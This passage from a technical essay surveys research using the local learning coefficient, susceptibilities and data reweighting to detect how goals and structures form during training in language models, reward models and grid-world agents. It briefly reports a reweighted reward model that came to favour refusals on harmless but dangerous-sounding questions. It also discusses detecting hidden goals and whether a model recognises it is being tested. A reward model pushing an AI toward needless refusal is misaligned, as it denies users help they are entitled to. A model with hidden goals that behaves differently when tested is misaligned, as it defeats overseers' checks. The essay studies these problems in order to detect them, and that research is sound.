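The LLC might still differ between the safe algorithm and the dangerous one. *Patterning* (2026) explains that the LLC determines which of several algorithms with equal loss the Bayesian posterior favours. But a difference in LLC would show only which algorithm is simpler. It would not identify the goal, and the simpler algorithm could be safe or dangerous.

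A more informative dataset would contain situations in which the possible goals call for different actions, such as levels with the coin in an unusual place. To build it, researchers must already know which goals to distinguish and must decide which action counts as correct. If they choose the action they want, a model with another goal may be on a steep slope of the loss for that data, where the rLLC is not defined. If they choose the model's own actions, the slope disappears, but the rLLC then measures how much those actions depend on a component, whether they come from a goal, a habit or a mistake.

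Text that describes goals doesn't solve this, because a model can predict the speech of a power-hungry character in a novel without having power as a goal. For reinforcement learning agents, *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for such text by replacing the loss with regret, which is how much less reward an agent gets than it would with the best possible behaviour.

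## Susceptibilities in language and reward models

Estimating an rLLC requires choosing a dataset, and each new dataset requires another round of sampling. Susceptibilities ease both restrictions. A susceptibility measures how a component would respond if some piece of text became slightly more common in the training data. Researchers can estimate susceptibilities for hundreds of thousands of tokens from one set of samples per component, then look for groups of tokens with similar responses without defining the groups in advance.

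### A response to slightly different data

The term comes from physics, where magnetic susceptibility measures how strongly a material magnetises in a weak external field. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, adapted it to neural networks. They start from the training data q and mix in a small share h of other data q′:

q_h = (1 − h) · q + h · q′

They also choose an observable φ, which is any number that depends on the parameters. To study an attention head, they use the excess loss L(w) − L(w*) when only that head's parameters vary. This is the same quantity that the rLLC estimator averages. Write ⟨φ⟩ for the average of φ over the localised posterior, the distribution near the checkpoint from which SGLD draws. The susceptibility χ is the rate at which this average changes as h rises from zero, divided by the constant a from the LLC estimator:

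χ = (1/a) · d⟨φ⟩_h / dh, at h = 0

A short calculation shows why nobody has to sample again for each change in the data. Let ΔL(w) be the loss of setting w on the new data minus its loss on the training data. Mixing in a share h changes the loss of w by h · ΔL(w), which multiplies its probability by a factor proportional to exp(−a·h·ΔL(w)). For small h, this factor is about 1 − a·h·ΔL(w), so the new average is

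⟨φ⟩_h ≈ ( ⟨φ⟩ − a·h·⟨φ·ΔL⟩ ) / ( 1 − a·h·⟨ΔL⟩ ) ≈ ⟨φ⟩ − a·h·( ⟨φ·ΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩·⟨ΔL⟩ )

The last bracket is the covariance of φ and ΔL, which is positive if the two tend to rise together. Therefore

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

The new data can be as small as one token y in one context x. Suppose the sampler draws a head's parameters four times, and each time we record φ and the value of ΔL for two such tokens.

| Draw | φ | ΔL for token A | ΔL for token B |
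|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Average | 0.03 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

The covariance is 0.005 for token A and −0.003 for token B, so the susceptibilities are −0.005 and +0.003. If a is 30 and token A makes up an extra 1% of the data, the average of φ should change by 30 × 0.01 × (−0.005) = −0.0015, from 0.03 to 0.0285. Exactly reweighting the four draws also gives 0.0285.

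In this example, changes to the head that damage the model overall also make token A harder to predict, so the head probably helps to predict it. Baker and colleagues call this "expression". The same changes make token B easier to predict, which suggests that the head normally lowers token B's probability, perhaps by favouring another continuation. They call this "suppression".

A token whose loss was the same in every draw would have a susceptibility of +0.0005 here rather than zero, because ΔL subtracts the average loss, which varies with φ. This offset is the same for every token, so Baker and colleagues remove it by subtracting each head's average susceptibility before they interpret the signs.

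Averaging the per-token values over a dataset gives the head's susceptibility to that dataset. This is roughly the rate at which the head's rLLC would change if the dataset became more common.

### Recovering known heads

Baker and colleagues tested the method on the two-layer language model with 16 attention heads from the previous sections. They took 20,000 tokens from each of several parts of the Pile and made a table for each layer, with a row for each token and a column for each head. They looked for patterns in the tables using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the rows vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. Each direction, or component, links a weighting of the heads to a ranking of the tokens, connecting part of the model with a pattern in the text.

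The first component accounts for 95.3% of the variance in the first layer and 99.1% in the second. All heads have similar weights in it. Its values are broadly positive for word endings and negative for word beginnings, which Baker and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model has learned to divide text into words.

The second component accounts for only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, but it separates the heads by function. Its weights are positive for the five heads in the induction circuit (the two previous-token heads, the current-token head and the two induction heads) and negative for the other 11. In the text, it contrasts word endings with the kind of repeated sequences that induction heads predict. The circuit's heads tend to express these sequences, while the other heads tend to suppress them. The circuit's heads also had positive weights in models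 trained with three other random seeds, although different heads played these roles in each model.

This is good evidence that the table contains information about function. If the signs in a layer were random but not all equal, they would match the known division of its eight heads about once in 127 tries. The third component is less clear because it includes three heads that earlier ablations had linked to closing brackets and others whose connection to brackets is uncertain.

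The per-token susceptibilities had very little correlation with the loss on each token or with the damage done by ablation. Pure noise would also be uncorrelated with both, but the susceptibilities recovered the induction circuit in four models, which noise would not do. They therefore probably measure something that ablation does not.

### Following the table through training

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, combined the two layers into one table with 260,000 rows and 16 columns and computed it at checkpoints throughout training. They plotted the table with UMAP, an algorithm that places points in two or three dimensions so that neighbours in the original data stay close. They sorted tokens into categories, such as word endings, numbers and repeated sequences, and plotted each head's average susceptibility for each category.

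At 900 steps, the picture is a long, thin body with the categories mixed together. By 17,500 steps, repeated sequences lie along one side and word endings along the other. Between 9,000 and 17,500 steps, when the induction heads formed, the second component's share of the variation among repeated sequences rose from 2.3% to 6.4%.

The averages changed before the picture did. For repeated sequences, they were small and negative until about 2,000 steps, then rose slowly at first and rapidly before 10,000. The LLC boundary that precedes the induction heads is at 8,500 steps. The early rise matches a direct measurement of the circuit, because the heads also began to read from and write to the same directions in activation space at about 2,000 steps. Category averages are therefore a promising source of early warning, but only for categories that someone has thought to track.

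In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to simulate colliding particles. They also found a susceptibility that changed as the network gained a new skill: the susceptibility to a physical property of the data changed sign at about the time the network learned to handle collisions. They had chosen that property for its physical meaning, so they were again detecting something they knew to look for.

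The search for unknown structure in the language model led to one discovery, a protrusion in the picture that Wang, Baker and colleagues named the spacing fin. By the end of training, it had appeared as a group of spaces, tabs and line breaks that follow other spacing tokens. Tokens near its outer edge tend to follow longer runs of spacing, sometimes several hundred tokens long, so the model seems to respond differently depending on how many spacing tokens came before. Researchers do not know the mechanism, which may involve many heads. The fin's prominence probably depends on the model's vocabulary, in which spaces are often separate tokens.

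All four seeds developed a fin by the end of training. In two of them, a group of spacing tokens first separated from the main body and later rejoined it, while in the other two it never separated. An alarm based on the separation seen in one run would have missed the fin in half of the models.

In the main run, the fin also became attached to another part of the body after 17,500 steps, during the long final stage where Hoogland and colleagues had found no significant change. This suggests that the model was still reorganising how it handled spaces, although a connection between two parts of a UMAP picture is weak evidence on its own.

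### How much depends on the picture?

UMAP distorts distances between groups that are far apart and can show clusters that do not exist. Wang, Baker and colleagues varied the number of neighbours it considers for each point, from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000, and ignored anything that did not appear in every version.

The induction result does not depend on UMAP, because PCA and the category averages both show it. The fin depends more on UMAP, since it is not visible in a plot of the first three principal components, where its tokens form a dense cluster inside the main body. The information that separates these tokens must lie in later components, none of which accounts for more than 0.4% of the variance.

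Some evidence for the fin comes directly from the table. The UMAP plot led Wang, Baker and colleagues to group spacing tokens by the minimum number of spacing tokens before them, and the heads' average susceptibilities changed as that number rose. So the differences between short and long runs are real, even if the fin's shape is partly a product of UMAP.

### Hundreds of patterns in Pythia-14M

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues replaced visual inspection with a clustering algorithm. They took 60,000 tokens from each of 13 parts of the Pile and computed 780,000 rows of susceptibilities for Pythia-14M, an open model with 14 million parameters. The algorithm works as follows:

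1. Subtract each row's average, which removes the uniform response that dominated the tables for the smaller model.

2. Connect each token to the tokens with the most similar rows.

3. Starting from a random token, look for a group with a low conductance, which is roughly the share of its connections that lead out of the group.

4. Set that group aside and start again from another token.

This produced 510 clusters, and UMAP served only to illustrate them. Many clusters separate uses of the same token. Asterisks that mean multiplication are in a different cluster from those that mark italics, as are opening brackets in "f(x)" from those in "(a)" before a multiple-choice answer. Other clusters group different tokens with the same function, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject.

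A language model wrote the labels and the researchers reviewed them. The researchers also examined 30 random clusters more closely, and in most of these a single theme described more than 90% of the tokens.

The theory behind the clusters uses the modes introduced by Chen and Murfet, which are components of the patterns in a body of text. A token's susceptibilities are a weighted sum of the model's responses to these modes, with weights that depend only on the text. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar weights, and therefore similar susceptibilities. Before the model has any structure for a mode, its response to that mode should be close to zero, so a detector could use a growing response as a sign that the structure is forming. However, the clusters come from a finished model, so they do not show when these responses grew.

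Gordon, Baker and colleagues compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found a matching feature for 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%). A missing match is not strong evidence against a cluster, because the features came from a larger model, Pythia-70M, and because each token could activate several features but belong to only one cluster.

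Gordon, Baker and colleagues also checked whether the Pythia-14M clusters held together in models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The clusters' conductance was well below 1 in every larger model, compared with about 1 for random groups of tokens. This shows that the larger models respond to many of the same patterns, but the test cannot detect patterns that only a larger model has learned. When they ran the clustering algorithm on the larger models directly, it found fewer clusters, between 241 and 358. Larger models have presumably learned more, so the method is probably missing more of their structure. They suggest this is because sampling becomes harder, distances between rows become noisier, and responses to additional patterns blur the clusters.

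### Choosing data to produce a structure

If susceptibilities predict how a change in the data affects a model, researchers can also ask which data would produce a change they want. Write χ for the table with observables as rows and pieces of data as columns, dh for a small change in how much each piece counts, and dμ for the resulting change in the averages of the observables. Leaving out constant factors,

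dμ = χ · dh

*Patterning* proposes solving this equation in reverse:

dh = χ† · dμ

Here χ† is the pseudo-inverse of the table. It gives the smallest change in the data that should produce the desired dμ, or come as close to it as possible. Developers then train a new model on the reweighted data.

Wang and Murfet first tried this on the induction circuit. They used the second principal component to choose tokens, and multiplied those tokens' contribution to the loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4. They trained four models at each weight. With a weight of 0, induction heads almost never formed. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed sooner and responded more strongly to repeated sequences. Models trained with the ordinary weight of 1 usually had one induction head, while those trained with a weight of 4 often had three.

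The experiment is useful because PCA, rather than a person, selected the tokens, although an engineer could have guessed that more repetition produces more induction heads. Wang and Murfet also stunted the spacing fin and grew a similar one for brackets and other delimiters. These results are better evidence than the picture alone that the fin reflects something the model learns from its data.

Their second experiment is closer to the problem of hidden goals. They trained small transformers to decide whether a string of brackets was correctly nested. The training data left out every string, such as "))((", that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is not correctly nested. A model could therefore score perfectly on this data by checking the nesting or just by counting. The omitted strings can be used to tell which rule a model learned, because only a model that counts accepts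 them.

Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 models that ranged from following one rule to following the other, and looked for training examples whose effect on the LLC differed greatly between the two solutions. They found one kind that would be nested without the extra closing brackets at the end, and another that had nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. They generated more examples of each kind and trained 100 models on each version of the data.

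| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested strings | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal strings | 0.497 |

With more almost-nested strings, all 100 models learned to count. Extra almost-equal strings had a weaker, opposite effect. Both rules classify all the added strings the same way, so the new examples did not simply teach the models the right answer for the omitted cases.

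However, one prediction failed. The almost-nested strings raised the LLC of the models that checked nesting, as intended. The almost-equal strings should have raised the LLC of the models that counted, but they lowered it for all models, and most of all for those that checked nesting. The result was still in the intended direction, but not for the reason the theory predicted. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes were too large for an approximation that holds only for small ones. A developer who relied on the theory to choose data for a safety-critical model would need to test the result independently.

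### Removing biases from a reward model

A reward model gives scores to answers, and reinforcement learning can use the scores to train a chat model. Developers train the reward model on pairs of answers in which one was preferred. Its loss on a pair is

−log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

where r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). If both answers get the same score, the loss is 0.69, and if the chosen one scores 2 points higher, it is 0.13.

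Reward models often learn to favour long or elaborately formatted answers, partly because the answers people prefer are more often the longer ones. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, tried to remove this bias from a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, a 9-billion-parameter open-weight model from Google. They trained the reward model on 74,508 preference pairs from a public dataset.

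They measured the bias with RM-Bench, a test in which the reward model has to score a correct answer above an incorrect one. Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The correct answer has a more elaborate style than the incorrect one in Easy comparisons, the same style in Normal comparisons, and a less elaborate style in Hard comparisons. A model that judged only the content would do equally well on all three.

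The observables were the average losses on these three groups, and the table recorded how giving more weight to each training pair would affect them. The desired change was (2, −1, −2), meaning a higher loss on Easy comparisons and a lower loss on Normal and Hard ones. Suppose more weight on a pair would change the three losses in proportion to (0.3, 0, −0.2). If we ignore a correction for correlations between the losses, the pair's score is 2 × 0.3 + (−1) × 0 + (−2) × (−0.2) = 1, so it receives more weight. A pair with the opposite effects scores −1 and receives less weight. About 5% of pairs ended up with negative weights, and Wang, Donoway and Murfet swapped the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs.

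They then trained new reward models on the reweighted data. They also tried a finer target with 15 losses, one for each level of difficulty in each of five subject areas. These are the average accuracies over five seeds, in per cent, with RewardBench 2 as a separate test:

| Test | Original data | Three losses | Fifteen losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
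| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| RM-Bench average | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

With the original data, the model scored below chance on Hard comparisons. The three-loss target raised its accuracy there by 14.2 percentage points and reduced the gap between Easy and Hard from 45 points to 17. The model became less biased, but its average accuracy barely changed. The finer target improved the RM-Bench average slightly but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points.

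In ordinary chat, accuracy on Hard comparisons rose from 29.9% to 65.9%, about the same as on Easy ones, while results for code hardly changed. As a serious side effect, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on Easy comparisons involving harmless questions that sound dangerous, where the correct choice is a helpful answer rather than a refusal.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which an answer was preferred to a short refusal less than half its length. The method had reduced the weight of these pairs, largely because of the difference in length. When the researchers restored the pairs' normal weights and retrained, the drop shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the improvement on Hard comparisons did not weaken. One of the method's main attractions is that researchers can trace a side effect to particular examples and test the explanation.

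The weights also improved accuracy on Hard comparisons in other models, without new susceptibility estimates. The gain was 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter one, but only 2.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture. Reusing the weights avoids repeating the estimates, which took about 2,000 hours of computing time on Nvidia B200 chips for the 9B model, not counting retraining. A rival method that suppresses formatting features in the finished reward model needs no training, and its best reported gain is 13.2 points, on a different model.

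Neither benchmark was a fully independent test, because Wang, Donoway and Murfet used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure the result, and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings. The changes in loss they requested were about as large as the losses themselves, far outside the range where the theory guarantees accurate predictions. They say the theory gives a direction for changing the data, but its success with changes this large is an empirical finding.

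The method also needs someone to specify the bias. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) used a language model to propose and refine possible biases, and found that a leading open-weight reward model often favours answers with redundant spacing or invented content. The targets above contrasted answers only by length and formatting, so they were not aimed at biases like these.

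This experiment is the closest the method has come to studying a model's preferences. A reward model ranks answers, and its rankings can later influence a chat model's goals. But the observables were benchmark losses, not properties of a particular component, so the experiment did not find an internal structure responsible for the bias toward long answers. It also started with a trained model whose bias was already known and did not investigate when the bias had formed.

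### Patterns about the model itself

The patterns reported in the small language models concern words, punctuation, repetition, mathematics and code. None of the reported patterns concerns a model's own identity, its training or whether it is being tested. This is unsurprising for the small language models, which were trained only to continue text from the Pile, a dataset from 2020, before chat models were common. Given their size and training, little would have led them to connect statements in that text with themselves. The results therefore don't show whether susceptibilities could reveal self-knowledge in a model that has it.

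Rarity alone might not prevent this. One Pythia-14M cluster contains only 60 of the 780,000 tokens, all dashes used as separators. The method can also distinguish identical tokens by their function, which detecting self-knowledge would require. A chat model might write "I was trained on text" as a statement about itself or as a robot's line in a requested story. Researchers could compute susceptibilities for the same words in both settings and see whether the difference grew during training. Both sentences would be part of the assistant's reply, so chat formatting could not explain the difference, although the style of the story might.

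*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes an approach that doesn't require a named pattern. It uses the same kind of sampler to flag anomalous behaviour in finished models, by checking whether the loss on a new input rises and falls with the loss on trusted examples. The method needs examples known to be normal. A flag shows that the model may be processing an input unusually, but it doesn't show whether self-knowledge is the cause.

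The bracket experiment is the closest parallel for goals, but Wang and Murfet already had models that followed each rule and could use the omitted strings to tell them apart. To steer training away from a harmful goal in the same way, developers would need a model with the goal, a model without it, and a test that distinguishes them.

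## Goals in reinforcement learning agents

Researchers can see what an agent steers towards by putting it in a new situation and watching where it goes. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* studies small agents that first learn to head for a corner and later for a piece of cheese. This study comes closest to measuring the geometry of training while a goal forms.

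### Regret in place of loss

A reinforcement learning agent has a policy, which gives each action a probability in each situation. In this study, the agent is a mouse on a grid. If it reaches the cheese after T steps, it earns a return of γ^(T−1), where the discount rate γ is slightly below 1, so a quick arrival is worth more. If it runs out of time, it earns nothing. Let R(w) be the average return of the policy with parameters w, and R_max the highest average return that any parameters can achieve. The regret is the difference:

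G(w) = R_max − R(w)

With γ = 0.98, a mouse that arrives after 10 steps earns 0.83, and one that arrives after 20 earns 0.68. A mouse that takes 20 steps when it could have taken 10 therefore has a regret of 0.15 on that level.

The regret then takes the place of the loss, both in the volume that defines the LLC and in the estimator:

λ̂ = a · ( average of G(w) over the draws − G(w*) )

R_max cancels in the subtraction, so the estimate does not require anyone to know the best possible return.

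The theory needed more work because an agent's actions affect which situations it meets. To evaluate one policy using games played by a second, the team weights each game by its probability under the first policy divided by its probability under the second. Suppose the second policy chose each of three moves with probability 0.5, and the first would choose them with probabilities 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5. The game's weight is (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 2.56. The probabilities of random events in the environment are the same under both policies, so they cancel.

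Using such weighted games as data, the team proved that the trade-off from the first section carries over to reinforcement learning. After n games, the posterior approximately prefers the policy with the smaller value of

n · G + λ · log n

The proof assumes that an optimal policy gets the best possible return practically every time. This is true, for example, if the same move in the same position always has the same effect.

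Regret also causes a practical problem because it can never exceed R_max, whereas the loss on a bad prediction can be arbitrarily high. If the sampler drifts far from the checkpoint, the mouse plays about as badly as an untrained one, and the estimate no longer describes the checkpoint. The team settled on five chains of 6,000 steps, with a = 1,000 and a localisation strength of 200. Each checkpoint took about five GPU-hours, while training a whole agent took about three on a slightly older graphics card. An alarm that checked many checkpoints this way would need far more computation than training.

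### From the corner to the cheese

The grid has 11 × 11 open cells and no inner walls. There are only 14,520 ways to place the mouse and the cheese, so the team could calculate regret exactly. The cheese was in a random cell in a fraction α of training levels and in the top-left corner in the rest. The main experiment used α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98 and trained 25 convolutional networks that differed only in their random seeds.

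Three policies appeared in order. The team assigned a checkpoint to a policy automatically when its action probabilities were close enough to that policy's.

| Policy | Behaviour | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting | Moves up or left at random | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| Corner | Takes a shortest route to the top-left corner, through the cheese if possible | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| Cheese | Takes a shortest route to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

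The team detected all three in 23 of the 25 runs. At each change of policy, regret dropped sharply while the LLC rose sharply, a pattern the team calls "opposing staircases". The average LLC estimates for corner and cheese policies are far apart, but individual estimates vary enough that a single estimate of 200 could come from either.

The LLC rose by a different amount per unit of regret removed in each of the two changes (p ≈ 0.0001), so it is not just the regret on a different scale. The overall size of the weights grew steadily throughout training, without steps. Even so, the regret on the training levels alone would have revealed both changes.

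The order also depends on the settings. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.6, agents skipped the corner policy and went straight from drifting to the cheese. Where the corner policy did appear, a simple formula predicted the number of training updates before it replaced drifting:

updates ≈ −180 + 688 · α + 15.1 / (1 − γ)

This was accurate to within about 9%. It gives about 990 updates for the main experiment. So in this small world, a developer could forecast one of the changes from the training settings alone.

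The Bayesian theory correctly predicts the direction of each change but not the timing. Under the corner policy, the mouse never moves right or down, so it reaches the cheese only when the cheese is above it, to its left, or both, which happens in 29% of random placements. The corner policy's regret on the training mix is about 0.37 higher than the cheese policy's, and its LLC is about 202 lower. If we ignore constants, the posterior should switch to the cheese policy at about 4,600 games. But a single training update uses 9,600 games, and the agents needed hundreds of updates even to reach the corner policy.

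### Equal returns from different policies

The experiment most relevant to an alarm used agents trained on both kinds of level but estimated the LLC only on levels with the cheese in the corner. On those levels, the corner policy and the cheese policy both take a shortest route to the cheese, so both have zero regret. They would act differently if the cheese were elsewhere.

The January 2026 abstract says that the LLC still detects the change, and suggests that this is because it captures the underlying algorithm rather than just performance. An appendix in a later version describes the result more cautiously. The change from the corner policy to the cheese policy is "frequently visible" as either a spike in the LLC or a rapid change in its slope, but the estimates vary much more than on the training mix, both within a run and between seeds.

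So the LLC can often reveal a change that the return on these levels does not, but it does not reliably distinguish the two policies. The LLC varies so much that a developer who received a finished agent could not use its value on corner levels to tell which policy the agent had. The word "frequently" also does not specify how often the LLC jumps when the policy stays the same, and an alarm would need such jumps to be rare.

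The LLC might plausibly change because the two policies differ in how much they depend on locating the cheese. If noise in the parameters disrupts that ability, a mouse that steers by the cheese's position can go wrong on a corner level. A mouse that always heads up and left depends on it much less, so its parameters can vary more without causing errors. But a lasting rise in the LLC would fit this explanation better than a spike that soon disappears. The spike might only reflect disruption in the network while the policy changes.

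The experiment also doesn't show that the LLC can detect a change of goal that has no effect on performance anywhere, because performance on the full training mix did change. The share of levels in which the mouse reached the cheese rose from 57.5% to nearly 100%. The result is relevant to a developer whose tests cover only some of the situations that occur in training. If the cheese is always in the corner during training, nothing rewards the mouse for learning the cheese policy, and it keeps heading for the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere.

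### Where the theory stops applying

As long as both kinds of level occur, every placement of the cheese has nonzero weight, so the same policies are optimal whatever the exact mix. The team uses this to justify comparing agents trained on different mixes with a single regret function. The argument requires α strictly between 0 and 1, but the corner-only measurements use α = 0.

At α = 0, the regret no longer depends on what the mouse would do if the cheese were elsewhere, so the corner policy and the cheese policy are both optimal, along with many others. An LLC still exists at each of these points, but for a different problem, in which the parameters can change the mouse's behaviour on all other levels without affecting the regret. The sampler might even move from one policy towards the other without increasing the regret, which could explain some of the high variance.

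The theory is only approximate on the training mix as well. It covers local minima, but training eventually leaves the drifting and corner policies through a series of small steps, which suggests that they are not true minima of the training regret. Even the cheese policy is not exactly at a minimum, because a network with finite weights gives every move some probability and can always lower its regret slightly by giving the best move more.

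### Changes inside a nearly fixed policy

Elliott and colleagues later applied susceptibilities to the same grid. They made particular starting positions slightly more common and calculated how six parts of the network would respond: three convolutional blocks, two fully connected layers and the output layer.

While the mouse was drifting or heading for the corner, the largest responses came from positions where the cheese was above the mouse, to its left, or both. Other positions had almost no effect until the mouse began to go straight for the cheese. These responses are more informative than an LLC curve because they show which situations the new structure applies to.

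To check the result, Elliott and colleagues altered the network's activations to push the mouse away from its chosen direction. The directions they had identified using susceptibilities were harder to disrupt on average. When they changed the mix of training levels, different directions tended to be robust.

Late in training, the susceptibilities and several measures of complexity declined together and the LLC fell gradually, although the policy hardly changed and the mouse still headed for the cheese. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as continuing internal reorganisation. An alarm set to detect any large change in geometry might therefore have been triggered when no new goal had formed.

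### Goal or route?

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* describes agents trained only on corner levels as learning "to desire only the top left corner". That description is too strong if, as in the first section, having a goal requires taking a different route to the same outcome when circumstances change. Under the drifting policy, the mouse moves up or left wherever it is, and it ends in the corner because the outer walls stop it there. It can do this without representing the corner as a destination.

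The corner policy is only slightly more goal-like, because the mouse adjusts its route to collect cheese on the way but never goes right or down to get it. The cheese policy is much more goal-like, because the mouse moves toward the cheese in whichever direction it lies and reaches it from every starting position. On an empty grid, however, the mouse can do this with a simple rule that compares its row and column with those of the cheese.

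In a few runs, the mouse also learned an intermediate policy that was optimal only when the mouse was on one side of the cheese. These agents seem to have learned the directions of travel in stages, rather than learning the goal of reaching the cheese all at once.

A better test would put the mouse in a pocket closed above and to the left, so that it has to move right or down before it can reach the corner. A mouse with the corner as its goal would take the detour, while one that only moves up and left would keep bumping into the wall. The same test works for the cheese policy with a wall between the mouse and the cheese. The agents would first need training in levels with many different walls, since a mouse that has never met an inner wall might be unable to plan a detour, whatever its goal.

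*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent trained to reach cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was near the top-right corner. When it was placed elsewhere, the same network went to the cheese in some mazes and to the area near the top-right corner in others. The researchers collected 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the two at a particular square. Features of the maze predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese.

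Reaching the old location through different mazes is better evidence that an agent has a destination than drifting into a corner on an empty grid. But this agent apparently had two destinations, and its surroundings affected which one it pursued. A single label such as "seeks cheese" would be wrong for many mazes, and a measurement averaged over all mazes could miss a change in when the agent pursues each destination.

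### Predicting preferences from training history

Researchers in a separate line of work, which they call developmental cognitive interpretability, try to predict goals without examining a network's parameters. They infer quantities such as preferences from behaviour and model how each stage of training changes them. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports the first such experiment.

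The agents were trained to reach an object in 8 × 8 mazes with random walls. Each object was one of four shapes in one of three colours, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on a single goal, and others trained on one goal and then another. Of the 298 agents, 108 trained without distracting objects and the rest trained with them.

Brown and Young then added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 possible objects. They tested each agent on all 276 possible pairs, with 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which of the two objects it reached first in each maze. The agents had to find their way around walls to objects in random places, so a fixed direction of travel could not explain their choices.

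The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young gave each of the 24 objects a score for each agent, such that the difference between two scores determines the probability of choosing one over the other:

P(A over B) = σ( score(A) − score(B) )

Here σ is the function from the reward model's loss in the previous section. If A scores 1 point more than B, the agent should choose A 73% of the time. If B also scores 1 point more than C, the agent should choose A over C 88% of the time. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right 89.7% of the time, although nothing in training had required the agents to rank objects.

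They developed a method called latent policy gradient to predict these preferences from the training history. It represents an agent by ten numbers, one for each colour and one for each shape. In the simplest version, an object's value is the sum of the numbers for its colour and its shape. Training on an object raises its value to a fixed target, and the two features share the increase.

For example, let the target be 4 and let all the numbers start at zero. An agent trains first on red crosses and then on red diamonds:

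| After training on | Red | Cross | Diamond | Value of a red cross | Value of a red diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red crosses | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Then red diamonds | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

When the second stage begins, a red diamond is already worth 2 because it is red. It needs only 2 more points, so "diamond" gains 1 instead of the 2 it would have gained without the first stage. The agent ends up preferring red crosses, even though it trained on red diamonds last. With the stages reversed, it would prefer red diamonds.

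Brown and Young observed each of these effects in their agents. Values from the first stage persisted, a repeated feature became stronger, and an already valued feature slowed the growth of a new one. In their full model, some features can also matter more than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour, which is common in convolutional networks.

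The full model has 57 parameters, shared by all 298 agents. It predicted the agents' preferences better than the alternatives the researchers tried, including a model that considered only the last stage of training. When fitted only to agents trained in one stage, it also successfully predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so there is only weak evidence that the model captures the effects of order. The researchers trained only one agent for each training history, so the results don't show how much preferences vary between random seeds.

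### What each approach detects

The LLC is estimated from a particular network's parameters, so it could in principle reveal a change that nobody expected. But it does not show what the network now pursues, or whether its goal changed at all. Latent policy gradient gives a specific answer, such as a preference for red objects, and can do so before training begins, which is a major advantage when developers need time to act. However, developers must already know which features could matter, and they need many similar agents whose preferences they can measure.

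Because the method uses only the training history, it makes the same prediction for every random seed, so it would not detect a run that developed unusual preferences. The LLC might detect one, but the variation between seeds in the grid experiments suggests that a small difference would be hard to see.

Researchers could combine the two approaches in Brown and Young's mazes. They would train agents on one goal, then on various second goals, and estimate the LLC only in mazes that contain the first goal. They would use latent policy gradient to predict which second goals should change the agents' preferences most. If the LLC changed most in the agents trained on those goals, even where their returns in the test mazes were equal, that would be much better evidence that the LLC responds to goals. If it changed equally in all the agents, it would probably be responding to further training in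 general.

Nobody has shown that either approach can trace how goals form in a language model. Elliott and colleagues discuss an extension to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a chat model learns from a reward model's scores, but they tested only the grid agents. The reward-model experiment in the previous section did not track goals in a model that acts.

The requirement that actions have predictable effects might be manageable for a single reply, where choosing a token adds it to the text, but in a conversation the user's next message is unpredictable. The larger difficulty for both approaches is finding an equivalent of moving the cheese. A chat model that gives honest answers might value honesty or high scores, and researchers would need situations where these values lead to different answers and where the model does not recognise that it is being tested.

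## A billion-parameter test and the step to frontier models

The experiments so far used either small networks or larger ones in which nobody had independently established how the relevant computation works. Ji and colleagues partly addressed this in November 2026. They used interventions alone to work out how Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, matches brackets. They then measured the geometry of every component throughout training and checked whether the measurements agreed with that account. Bracket matching doesn't involve self-knowledge, but a method that can't follow a known circuit in a model this size is unlikely to follow an unknown one.

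### A circuit for closing brackets

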